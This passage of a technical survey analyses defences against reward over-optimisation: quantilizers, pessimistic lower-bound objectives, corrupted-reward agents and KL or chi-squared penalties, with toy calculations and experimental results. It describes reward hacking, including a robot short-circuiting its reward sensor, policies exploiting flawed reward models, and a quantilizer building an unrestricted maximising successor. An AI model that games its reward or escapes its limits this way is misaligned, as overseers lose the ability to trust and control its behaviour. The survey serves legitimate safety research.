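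Designers can also choose tasks that have many safe solutions. Suppose the goal is to make a single paperclip, the score stops rising once one exists, and the steel and tools are already on the table. Many harmless plans then reach the highest score, so a random choice among the best plans will probably be harmless. Designers need to know beforehand that an easy, safe plan exists, which is reasonable to expect for a paperclip but much less so for a new drug.

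Demski and Garrabrant derive q from an acceptable level of risk. If the designers can tolerate an expected overestimate of r, they set q = k/r. In the toy case, r = 1.3 gives q = 0.10. Demski and Garrabrant also ask how anyone would estimate k or choose r. They warn that raising r seems to improve performance while adding risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

The theoretical limit rises gradually as q falls, doubling each time q is halved. The danger is that the proxy scores don't show when q is too low. In the toy case, lowering q from 0.10 to 0.06 reduces the average V to zero while the average U rises slightly, so a team that sees only the scores would have every reason to lower q again.

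The range of settings in which a quantilizer is both useful and safe may also be narrow. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a base distribution made by prompting a language model to act as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. With very few samples, the system is about as safe and as capable as such a person, so it is unlikely to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. Drawing more samples produces better plans, but they are less typical, and some of the least typical may come from the model imitating a deceptive AI that pretends to be a good scientist.

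The extra power also requires many samples. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples provides about ten bits of selection, where each bit means discarding the worse half of the remaining options. The post suggests that a larger model trained for longer would probably be more competitive. A commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that are not generative models at all, when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter is more worried about training distributions that are unsafe to begin with. This reply seems right about the purpose of quantilizers, but it restricts them to tasks people can already nearly do.

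A quantilizer also needs some variety in its base distribution. If a model could predict almost exactly what a person would do in each situation, it would put nearly all its probability on one action and leave the quantilizer little to choose between. The remaining variation might reflect the model's errors more than the person's habits, so the highest-scoring fraction could consist mostly of errors.

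### One choice or many

The 1/q cap applies to a single choice. A system that trades shares every day makes many choices, and it can become far more than 1/q times as likely to cause some kinds of harm.

Costs that add up are the easier case. Suppose each of T trades has a hidden cost that averages k for human traders, and earlier trades don't affect the cost of later ones. If the system quantilizes each trade separately, its expected total cost is at most Tk/q. The human traders' expected total is Tk, so the system is at most 1/q times as harmful as they are, however many trades it makes.

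Quantilizers protect much less well against harms that require a coincidence across steps. Suppose the human traders at a fund buy a certain share on half of all days, more or less at random, and buying it ten days in a row would corner the market. They would do this by chance in about one ten-day period in 1,024. If buying scores higher than not buying, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 buys every day and always corners the market. Doubling the probability of buying on each day makes the whole sequence 1,024 times as likely. In general, a sequence of T choices can become up to (1/q)^T times as likely as under the base distribution.

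One remedy is to quantilize whole plans. The system samples complete ten-day plans from the base distribution, ranks them by total score and picks one from the top fraction q. No plan then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, however many steps it has. But this allows much less selection at each step. If an overall factor of 10 is split equally over ten steps, the factor at each step can be only about 1.26, which amounts to discarding the worst 21 per cent of the options. Over a hundred steps, each step could discard only about 2 per cent.

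In *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, Vanessa Kosoy studies quantilizers in Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of sequential choice, in which an agent moves between states and receives rewards. Kosoy replaces the general hidden cost with an unknown penalty term in the reward function. Under this assumption, the best policy needs only the current state to choose an action, and it needn't change over time if future rewards are discounted at a constant rate. Kosoy also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding this policy, and so concludes that quantilizing is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation.

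Much depends on the assumption about the penalty. A penalty on individual steps can't represent the harm of ten purchases in a row unless the state records how many purchases the fund has already made. Designers who don't know which coincidences are dangerous may not know what the state should record.

### Corrupted rewards in sequential problems

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper's quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

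This agent has no base distribution, so it relies on corrupt states being rare and good ones being common. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let a fraction ε of states be corrupt. Suppose that, for every threshold δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a reward of δ or more. In the worst case, every corrupt state passes the threshold and has a true reward of 0. The agent's average true reward is then at least δ(1 − ε/(1 − δ)). The best threshold is δ = 1 − √ε, which guarantees (1 − √ε)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent gets at least about 0.94 on average. Under the same conditions, ordinary reinforcement learning can get almost no true reward.

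Whether randomising helps depends on what the agent randomises over. Everitt and colleagues describe a problem in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt one, so common exploration methods that randomise over actions spend nearly all their time in the corrupt state. An agent that instead chooses at random between the two states reaches the good one half the time.

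Few real tasks allow an agent to collect high rewards by staying in one place. An agent that has to keep moving must choose among policies, and picking at random from the highest-scoring ones may offer no protection. If many routes pass through a single corrupt state with a very high observed reward, the highest-scoring policies can all visit it. A quantilizer over whole plans avoids this problem if its trusted demonstrators rarely visit the state, because its total probability of visiting the state, by any route, is at most 1/q times theirs.

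Everitt and colleagues have no trusted demonstrators, so they sample only among policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states, favouring policies with larger sets. Their guarantee can be very weak if the agent spends much of its time travelling between rewards. They also say this general agent is impractical, because it would have to estimate the value of every fixed policy.

They compared the simpler agent with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. There were one, two or four goal squares worth 0.9 each, and the empty squares were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. The last column gives the average for an agent that chooses evenly among the corrupt square and the goal squares.

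| Goal squares | Q-learning | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

Q-learning settled on the corrupt square almost every time. With two or four goal squares, the quantilizing agents came fairly close to choosing evenly. With one goal square they did worse, especially at δ = 0.8, even though the same two squares pass all three thresholds. Randomising improved the average result but did not make any single run safe, and results varied widely between runs because an agent that settles on the corrupt square gets almost no true reward from then on.

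### Quantilizing as optimisation with limited output

A broader objection is that quantilizing is just another way of limiting an AI system's output. According to this argument, a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimiser that must specify its strategy in log₂(1/q) bits, which is ten bits for q = 1/1,024.

Suppose the base distribution gives each strategy that takes n bits to describe, including the best one, a probability of about 2^−n. Every strategy in the top 2^−n of the distribution then scores at least as well as the best n-bit strategy, so a quantilizer with q = 2^−n matches the optimiser.

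Conversely, an optimiser that can output slightly more than n bits can match a quantilizer that samples from the top 2^−n of the base distribution. In a numbered list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution, about one in 2^n belongs to that top fraction, so the first of these will probably appear within a few times 2^n entries. Its position takes only slightly more than n bits to write down, so the optimiser can select it. Both results hold up to a fixed number of extra bits. On this view, anyone who thinks that restricting output is not enough to make a very capable system safe should also reject quantilizers.

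The equivalence concerns scores on the proxy, though, and safety depends on the base distribution. If people steering a robot with a joystick make coffee half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 over their behaviour always makes coffee, and its two bits of selection only choose among things that people might have done. If the base distribution were random motor commands, nearly all of them would just make the robot twitch. The quantilizer would need a tiny q to make coffee at all, and selection that strong could just as well find a harmful plan with a high score. The first half of the argument also assumes that every short strategy has a reasonable probability, but a short, disastrous strategy can have almost no probability in a distribution of human behaviour.

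The guarantee weakens quickly on difficult tasks. If the base distribution would produce a good enough plan only once in 2^40 attempts, the quantilizer needs 40 bits of selection. Its limit on hidden harm is then about a trillion times the base average, which gives no protection unless that average is extremely small.

### Successors that do not quantilize

Demski and Garrabrant also point out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. A successor that maximises the proxy U will usually score higher on U than one that samples from a trusted distribution, so ranking actions by U favours building the maximiser.

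A quantilizer delegates to a maximiser at most 1/q times as often as its base distribution does, which provides some protection. A base distribution of human actions also contains no examples of people switching off their own quantilizing procedure, since people don't have one. But programmers often write software that searches for the highest score, and launching such a program may look ordinary. The base rate of such delegation could therefore be substantial, especially if the task is programming. Repeated choices make the problem worse, since a single unrestricted successor ends the protection. Designers who want to rely on the 1/q limit would have to check how often their demonstrators hand decisions to an optimiser, and perhaps remove those demonstrations.

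### Experiments with quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which maximising the proxy leads to bad behaviour. In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finishing line as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a robot should move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game score, and the true objective is that score minus a penalty for the time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers.

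| Task | Demonstrations | What the proxy maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over | Substantially better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Trapped the ball indefinitely | Somewhat worse |

For each task, Carey compared his trained quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy. The quantilizer results come from five random seeds. The paper's text gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results figure shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The only clear success is at 0.01.

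The quantilizers got a higher true reward than the proxy maximisers in all three tasks. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilizing "outperforms baselines on these tasks", but it consistently outperformed only the maximisers. Imitation is a more useful comparison, because a maximiser that falls over or never reaches the finish is easy to beat. Plain imitation usually did as well as quantilizing or better, and the evidence that quantilizing adds anything to imitation comes from one setting in one task.

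The results also differ from what the theory would predict. The quantilizer has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because that is the only one of the three tasks in which the proxy never underrates an action, yet quantilizing did best in Hopper. One likely reason is that human players who leaned further forward in Hopper also tended to perform better, so selecting demonstrations by the proxy selected better examples.

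The amount of data may matter too. At q = 0.01, the network had about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, even the proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell, which suggests that the networks had not learned to imitate the selected demonstrators. These results are therefore better evidence about training a network on few examples than about the theorem.

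In Hopper, the one case where quantilizing clearly helped, the agent was not strictly a quantilizer. The players could push each joint fully one way, fully the other way or not at all, but the trained network used the average of the movements it predicted, so it could apply forces that no player had used.

No one appears to have published a test of a quantilizer on a language model, although sampling and ranking answers would be a simple way to run one. Later posts listed under quantilization on LessWrong include formal frameworks, a toy model and further work by Kosoy on calculating policies.

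The closest experiment on language models is probably *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which compares best-of-n with soft best-of-n, a version that also draws n answers but picks one at random, favouring higher scores. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters generated 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the proxy reward models were trained on the preferences of a gold reward model. Where over-optimisation occurred, best-of-n improved to a peak and then got worse as n grew. With a well-chosen setting, soft best-of-n reached the peak and avoided the decline. Where the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best policy was the reference policy, as in the toy case without good answers.

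These results support the idea of limiting selection, but they don't test a quantilizer's rule for doing so. Soft best-of-n never makes an answer more than n times as likely as the base policy does, which is the same limit as ordinary best-of-n. Within that limit it still favours the highest scores, whereas a quantilizer treats everything in its top fraction alike. It is still an open question which of the two does better on real reward models.

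## Pessimistic objectives: optimising a lower bound on reward

Unlike a quantilizer, a pessimistic objective accounts for how strong the evidence is for each score. It lowers each score by the amount it could plausibly be too high, so unfamiliar answers lose more of their score than answers that people have judged many times.

### From a worst case to a penalty

Suppose a judge, human or machine, has labelled a sample of answers. Many reward functions will be consistent with the labels, and a policy that does well under one of them may do badly under another. Pessimism means choosing the policy whose worst-case reward is best:

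π̂ = argmax_π min_{r ∈ R} E_π[r],

where R is the set of reward functions consistent with the data and E_π[r] is the average reward under policy π. Quantilizers fit this definition too. Their set contains every V that never exceeds U and falls short of it by at most k on average under the base distribution. The methods in this section build R from labels instead, so it shrinks as labels accumulate.

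The search over R often reduces to a subtraction. Suppose the data imply that the reward of each answer a is within w(a) of its estimate r̂(a), and that the errors can vary independently across answers. Then, in the worst case for any policy, every answer is worth only r̂(a) − w(a), so the best choice is the answer with the highest such lower bound.

So far the toy case has taken the proxy scores as given. Now suppose the system has to estimate them from a judge's labels. The judge's average verdict on each kind of answer equals that kind's U, and single verdicts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 2. An estimate from m labels of one kind of answer has a standard error of 2/√m, so a width of three standard errors is 6/√m. The judge labels 400 answers in the base policy's proportions, and for simplicity the estimates equal U exactly.

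| | Estimated reward | Times seen | Width | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 360 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Good | 2 | 36 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Exploit | 3 | 4 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

A maximiser would choose the exploit, but the pessimistic system chooses the good answer because four labels are too few to establish that the exploits' score of 3 is accurate. It makes this choice without any information that exploits are harmful.

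### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose 100 answers are all worth 0 and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average, so the winner looks much better than it is. This is regressional Goodhart, which does little harm when every estimate is equally noisy.

Real data are uneven, however. If we add one familiar answer that is worth 1 and whose estimate has no error, the maximiser chooses it only if the other 100 estimates are all below 1. The probability of this is about 3 in 100 million. If the system first subtracts three standard errors from each estimate, an unfamiliar answer wins only if its estimate was above 4 before the subtraction, so the familiar answer wins about 99.7 per cent of the time.

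Pessimism also needs less from the data. Write L(a) for the lower bound r̂(a) − w(a), and suppose that no estimate is off by more than its width. For any other policy π,

E_π[r] − E_π̂[r] ≤ E_π[r] − E_π̂[L] ≤ E_π[r] − E_π[L] ≤ 2E_π[w].

The first step holds because L never exceeds the real reward. The second holds because π̂ has the highest average L of any policy, and the third because L is never more than two widths below the real reward. The pessimistic policy can therefore do worse than π by at most twice π's average width. In the toy case with 400 labels, it can be at most 2 points worse than a policy that always gives good answers, as measured by the judge's average verdicts.

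For a maximiser, the same kind of argument gives a limit of E_π[w] plus the average width of the answers the maximiser chooses. These answers tend to have large errors, so the limit is useful only if the data cover everything the maximiser might choose.

Coverage is how well the data represent the actions a policy would take. A common measure, for which lower is better, is the sum of π(a)²/D(a) over all answers, where D is the distribution of the labelled answers. This equals one plus the chi-squared divergence of π from D. In the toy case it is about 11 for always giving good answers and 100 for always giving exploits. A pessimistic system's guarantee relative to the policy of always giving good answers depends on that policy's value of 11, whereas a maximiser's guarantee depends on the worst value for any policy, which is 100. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the pessimistic guarantee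 still holds relative to the best policy they cover well.

### Two ancestors

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) applied pessimism to hand-written rewards before researchers applied it to preference data. It treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and assumes that the designer chose it because it produced good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. Suppose those environments contained grass and dirt but no lava. The written reward would have worked equally well there whether lava was harmless or terrible, so it provides no evidence about lava. Reward functions that make crossing lava disastrous therefore remain plausible, and a robot that later meets lava will go round it if it plans for the worst of the plausible reward functions.

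Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the same principle to an agent's world-models, each of which predicts both observations and rewards. The agent assigns a probability to each model. At every step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold β, such as 95 per cent, and follows the policy with the best worst-case performance across those models. A larger β includes less probable models and makes the agent more cautious.

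Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. Before acting, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to its current probabilities, and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero.

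The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Designers first pick a class of events of limited complexity and a suitable set of world-models. For any event in the class, a high enough β makes it as likely as they want that either the mentor causes the event before the agent does or it never happens. The designers don't need to know how to describe the event.

The intuition is that the set can contain a world-model that matches reality until the event occurs and predicts no reward from then on. Until the event happens, the agent's experience provides no evidence against this model, so it never becomes less probable relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the agent always plans for this model, and so always expects to lose all future reward if it causes the event.

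The same reasoning applies to welcome events. If "a patient recovers" belongs to the class, an agent working on an incurable disease would leave the first cure to its mentor. The theorem also requires the agent's models to include the true world. Cohen and Hutter accept that the calculations are intractable in general, so their result shows what pessimism could achieve in principle but does not give engineers a design they could build.

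### Lower bounds from comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derive a lower bound on rewards learned from people's choices between answers. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer, such as the values in the last hidden layer of a pre-trained language model. Their estimate of the weights, θ̂, is the one that makes the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.

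The certainty of each weight depends on which comparisons the judges made. If they often compared answers that differed in length but were equally polite, the weight on length can be estimated much more precisely than the weight on politeness. Zhu and colleagues summarise this in a matrix Σ, built from the feature differences in all the compared pairs. Their plausible set is an ellipsoid around θ̂ that is narrow in well-tested directions and long in neglected ones. The worst case over this set has an exact formula, again an estimate minus a width.

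They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy falls short of the best policy by at most

C × √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)) × ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖.

This version leaves out a small term that the theorem needs when the comparisons don't test every direction. Here C is a constant, n is the number of comparisons and γ shrinks quickly as the possible range of rewards grows. The first factor is ordinary statistical error, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The second factor, the coverage condition, contains the best policy's average features φ* but not those of any other policy. It is large only if the best policy relies on differences that the judges seldom tested. The theorem also holds if any other policy replaces the best one.

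The reference vector v is necessary because comparisons measure only differences in reward. If all answers share a feature, no comparison can determine its effect on reward. Without v, that feature could make the width grow without limit, even though it makes no difference to the choice. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

They also construct a problem with four actions in which choosing the action with the highest estimate loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This kind of error can persist as the data set grows if nearly all the new comparisons involve the same few answers and a rival answer appears in only a handful. They prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic rate by more than a constant factor when the data is only guaranteed to cover the best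 policy.

These results concern a reward with fixed features, but a neural network's features usually change during training. Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly usable for such networks, and they suggest approximations. One is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and they see their analysis as a theoretical justification for it.

### Pessimism without a reward model

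Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It inverts the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ. An answer's reward is then λ times the logarithm of its density ratio, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so developers can fit these implied rewards to the recorded choices as they would fit a reward model, but by adjusting the policy itself.

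DPO does not account for errors in the implied rewards, so it can over-optimise those rewards. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO prevent this in theory, but their guarantees hold only if developers know the distribution from which the compared answers came, or start from a policy that resembles it. Developers often can't meet either condition. For example, UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons, includes answers from proprietary models such as GPT-4, whose probabilities are not available to people training other models.

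*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, a method that infers uncertainty from the comparisons themselves. PEPO divides the comparisons into L separate subsets and trains one policy on each with a slightly more cautious form of DPO. It then puts the policies on a common scale and gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any of them assigns to it. An answer that looks good in only one subset therefore becomes unlikely. Like reward-model ensembles, PEPO uses disagreement between separately trained models as its measure of uncertainty.

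Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount of order

√(C* × e^Rmax × X × A² × log(1/δ)/N),

where C* is the coverage measure given earlier for the comparison policy, Rmax is the highest possible reward, X is the number of prompts, A is the number of possible answers and N is the number of comparisons. The gap is measured in average reward minus the KL penalty. As with the bound of Zhu and colleagues, only one policy needs good coverage.

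The theorem is a poor numerical guide to language models. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10^44 possible ten-token answers, and the bound contains the square of that number. The theorem also requires more policies than the experiments used. Even for one prompt with three possible answers, L must be at least 19 to give 95 per cent confidence, whereas the main experiments worked best with two or three policies.

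The experimental results are more encouraging than these numbers. Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and measured how often their answers beat the initial model's on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off when L was large enough. The table compares PEPO with two earlier pessimistic versions of DPO, each at its best epoch.

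| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Each method is shown at its best epoch, so PEPO's lead isn't simply due to the others training for too long. Developers could not easily have found those epochs in advance, because stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss selected a worse model. Splitting the data among too many policies reduced PEPO's performance on two of the models, since each policy then had fewer comparisons to learn from.

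### Turning unfamiliarity into a penalty

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, obtain an uncertainty penalty for an existing reward model without retraining it. They reverse a technique called curiosity, which encourages a reinforcement learning agent to explore by rewarding it for reaching states that a second network predicts badly. Yu and colleagues treat bad predictions as a reason to avoid an answer. Their method, which they call caution, has four steps:

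1. They sample answers from the language model to a set of training questions. The answers need no labels.
2. They train a small predictor network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of each answer, taken from its tenth layer. The reward model itself stays fixed.
3. For each new candidate answer, they measure the squared difference between the predicted and actual representations. This tends to be small for familiar kinds of answer and large for unfamiliar ones.
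4. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score, and best-of-n returns the answer with the highest result.

The main experiments use a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, a reward model from the OpenAssistant project and up to 512 answers per question. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested it on other GSM8K questions, the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

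| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. At n = 512, accuracy with caution was 9.6 percentage points, or 13.4 per cent, above the reward model's. Yu and colleagues describe a gain of 15.5 per cent because they compare caution's best result with the reward model's final one. The table also shows accuracy with caution falling 1.5 points from its peak, although they write that it improves monotonically with n.

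The other two tasks are harder to interpret as a success for pessimism. Choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model's scores were so misleading that a penalty could only partly correct them. A lower bound on reward is most useful when the underlying estimate contains some information, and here it apparently contained very little.

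Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, a long, incorrect answer ranked first among 1,000 by reward but 996th after the penalty. It lacked the marker that the instructions required before the final number. A correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues note that most answers to the easier problems are correct but some break the format, and that selecting familiar answers filters these out. A simple format check as a baseline could have shown how much of the improvement depends on detecting anything subtler.

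The comparisons they did run support the choice of representation. When the predictor had to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's features, final accuracy on GSM8K never exceeded 74.9 per cent, compared with 81.0 per cent for caution in the same test. Caution also resisted the decline better than three softer forms of best-of-n, including one that penalises chi-squared divergence. Combining caution with these methods gave results about as stable as caution alone.

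Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified model. Answers are points drawn from a normal distribution, and both the true reward and the proxy are linear. The proxy matches the true reward along some directions of variation and adds a spurious reward along others. If a predictor is trained only on answers without the spurious variation, its error on a new answer is roughly proportional to the amount of spurious variation in that answer. With a suitable penalty, the average gap in value between the chosen answer and the best candidate stays below a fixed limit as n grows, while the best candidate's value keeps rising.

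In this theoretical model, however, the expected true reward of ordinary best-of-n also keeps rising with n, because it is a fixed fraction of the best candidate's (about 71 per cent if the spurious and genuine parts of the score vary equally). The theorem explains why caution can gain more from extra samples, but not why accuracy falls without it. The theory also assumes different training data from the experiment, where the predictor is trained on answers from the same language model that produces the candidates. An exploit that the language model produces often would appear in those answers and look familiar to the predictor.

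In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use a similar signal during reinforcement learning. They train a reward model to discard information that doesn't help it predict preferences, and find that answers exploiting the reward model become outliers in the compressed representation. They penalise answers for their distance from the answers the model gave before reinforcement learning, and say that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective within that representation. They used GPT-4 to identify the exploiting answers, so the finding applies to exploits that GPT-4 can recognise.

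### More labels from the same flawed judge

All of these widths shrink as more data are collected, which is appropriate for random error but not for a judge who is consistently wrong. If the judge in the toy case labelled 10,000 answers instead of 400, the widths would shrink even if the judge kept making the same error.

| | Estimated reward | Times seen | Width | Lower bound | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
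| Ordinary | 0 | 9,000 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Good | 2 | 900 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Exploit | 3 | 100 | 0.6 | 2.4 | −10 |

With fewer than about 47 labels, the pessimistic system now chooses ordinary answers. It chooses good answers from there up to 1,600 labels, and exploits beyond that. The true value of its choices goes from 0 to 2 and then to −10, so collecting more data eventually makes the system much worse.

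The lower bound of 2.4 is correct for the judge's average verdict on exploits, which is 3. But it bounds only the reward measured by the labels, and the judge overrates every invented source in the same way. Allowing for sampling error does not correct this systematic bias. With 400 labels, pessimism helped only because exploits happened to be rare as well as overrated.

A wider margin does not necessarily fix this. Deducting an extra 5 points from every answer to allow for bias leaves the ranking unchanged. The designers need to deduct more from answers the judge is more likely to overrate, which requires some idea of where the judge is unreliable. Penalising departures from a reference policy is one way to do this, because it lowers the scores of answers that are rare under that policy, however many labels they have.

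### Wrong widths and excessive caution

Even with correct labels, the plausible set can exclude the truth. Suppose the judge now reports V correctly, but the reward model has no feature that separates invented sources from real ones. It treats good answers and exploits as one group, whose average value is (9 × 2 − 10)/10 = 0.8. After 10,000 labels this group has been seen 1,000 times, so exploits worth −10 get the group's lower bound of 0.8 − 0.19 = 0.61. If optimisation then shifts the policy towards exploits within the group, the bound will not reflect the loss in value. Zhu and colleagues rule out this failure by assuming that the reward is linear in known features, and Cohen and Hutter do so by assuming that the true world is among the models.

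The widths can also be large for answers that are well tested. Barla and colleagues demonstrate this with three actions. The best one makes up 93 per cent of the data, but the reference policy takes it only once in 4,000 times and nearly always takes a worse one. χ²PO, an earlier pessimistic method, measures uncertainty by distance from the reference policy, so it assigns the most uncertainty to the best-tested action and rejects it. PEPO measures disagreement between subsets of the data and finds the best action once it has enough comparisons.

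A related problem appeared in the caution experiments, where the more elaborate predictors reproduced the reward model's features with about half the error of the simpler ones but led to slightly lower accuracy on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues suggest that a predictor can become so good that it also reproduces the features of unfamiliar answers. Its error is therefore useful for ranking answers by familiarity, but it is not a calibrated estimate of how wrong the reward might be.

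Finally, a system can be so cautious that it rejects useful new answers. Suppose the rare answers in the toy case were worth 3. With 400 labels, their lower bound would still be 0.0, and the system would keep giving good answers worth 2. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Barla and colleagues found that taking the lowest probability among their policies could also be too conservative. They tried subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average probability instead. Their proof needs a multiple of √(L − 1) for L policies, or 1.4 for three, but 0.1 worked better in practice.

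Collecting labels where uncertainty is greatest can reduce the reward lost to caution. Zhu and colleagues point out that their matrix Σ can be used to find which pairs of answers would be most informative to compare. In the toy case, the rare answer's lower bound overtakes the good answer's once the judge has seen it ten times, so six more labels are enough. Those labels also show whether the rare answer is worth 3 or −10 if the judge is accurate, but with the flawed judge from before, they lead the system to choose the exploit sooner.

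## Penalties for leaving a reference policy: KL and chi-squared

A penalty for leaving a reference policy depends only on how often that policy gives each answer, so unlike a pessimistic penalty, it doesn't shrink as labels accumulate. It therefore still discourages exploits after a flawed judge has labelled many of them, but it discourages an answer that is equally rare under the reference policy just as strongly, even if an accurate judge has approved that answer a thousand times.

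The protection given by a penalty for leaving the reference policy depends on the measure of distance. KL divergence, the usual choice for language models, needs the strongest assumptions about the proxy's errors.

### The best policy under each penalty

With a KL penalty of strength λ, training aims for the policy P with the highest value of E_P[U] − λ KL(P‖D), where D is the base distribution. The solution is

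P*(a) = D(a) e^(U(a)/λ)/Z, where Z = E_D[e^(U/λ)].

To see why, take any policy P and write out its KL divergence from P*. It equals KL(P‖D) − E_P[U]/λ + log Z, so

E_P[U] − λ KL(P‖D) = λ log Z − λ KL(P‖P*).

The term λ log Z is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best choice is P*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayes' rule, with D as the prior, e^(U/λ) as the evidence and P* as the posterior. No one can calculate P* by listing every possible answer, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one way to approximate it.

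For a chi-squared penalty, let the target be E_P[U] − (λ/2) χ²(P‖D), where the half only tidies the algebra. Setting the derivative to the same constant for every answer the policy still gives produces the density ratio

P(a)/D(a) = max{0, (U(a) − τ)/λ},

with τ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The ratio now rises in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially, and answers that score below τ disappear. In the toy case, the two penalties give these policies:

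| Penalty | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average U | Average V | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, λ = 7.5 | 87.2% | 11.4% | 1.4% | 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| KL, λ = 2 | 75.7% | 20.6% | 3.8% | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| KL, λ = 1 | 51.0% | 37.7% | 11.4% | 1.09 | −0.38 | 0.53 | 2.2 |
| KL, λ = 0.5 | 9.1% | 49.9% | 41.0% | 2.23 | −3.10 | 2.17 | 18.6 |
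| Chi-squared, λ = 1 | 71.1% | 25.1% | 3.8% | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Chi-squared, λ = 0.46 | 48.9% | 44.0% | 7.1% | 1.09 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| Chi-squared, λ = 0.21 | 0% | 85.7% | 14.3% | 2.14 | 0.29 | 2.31 | 9.2 |
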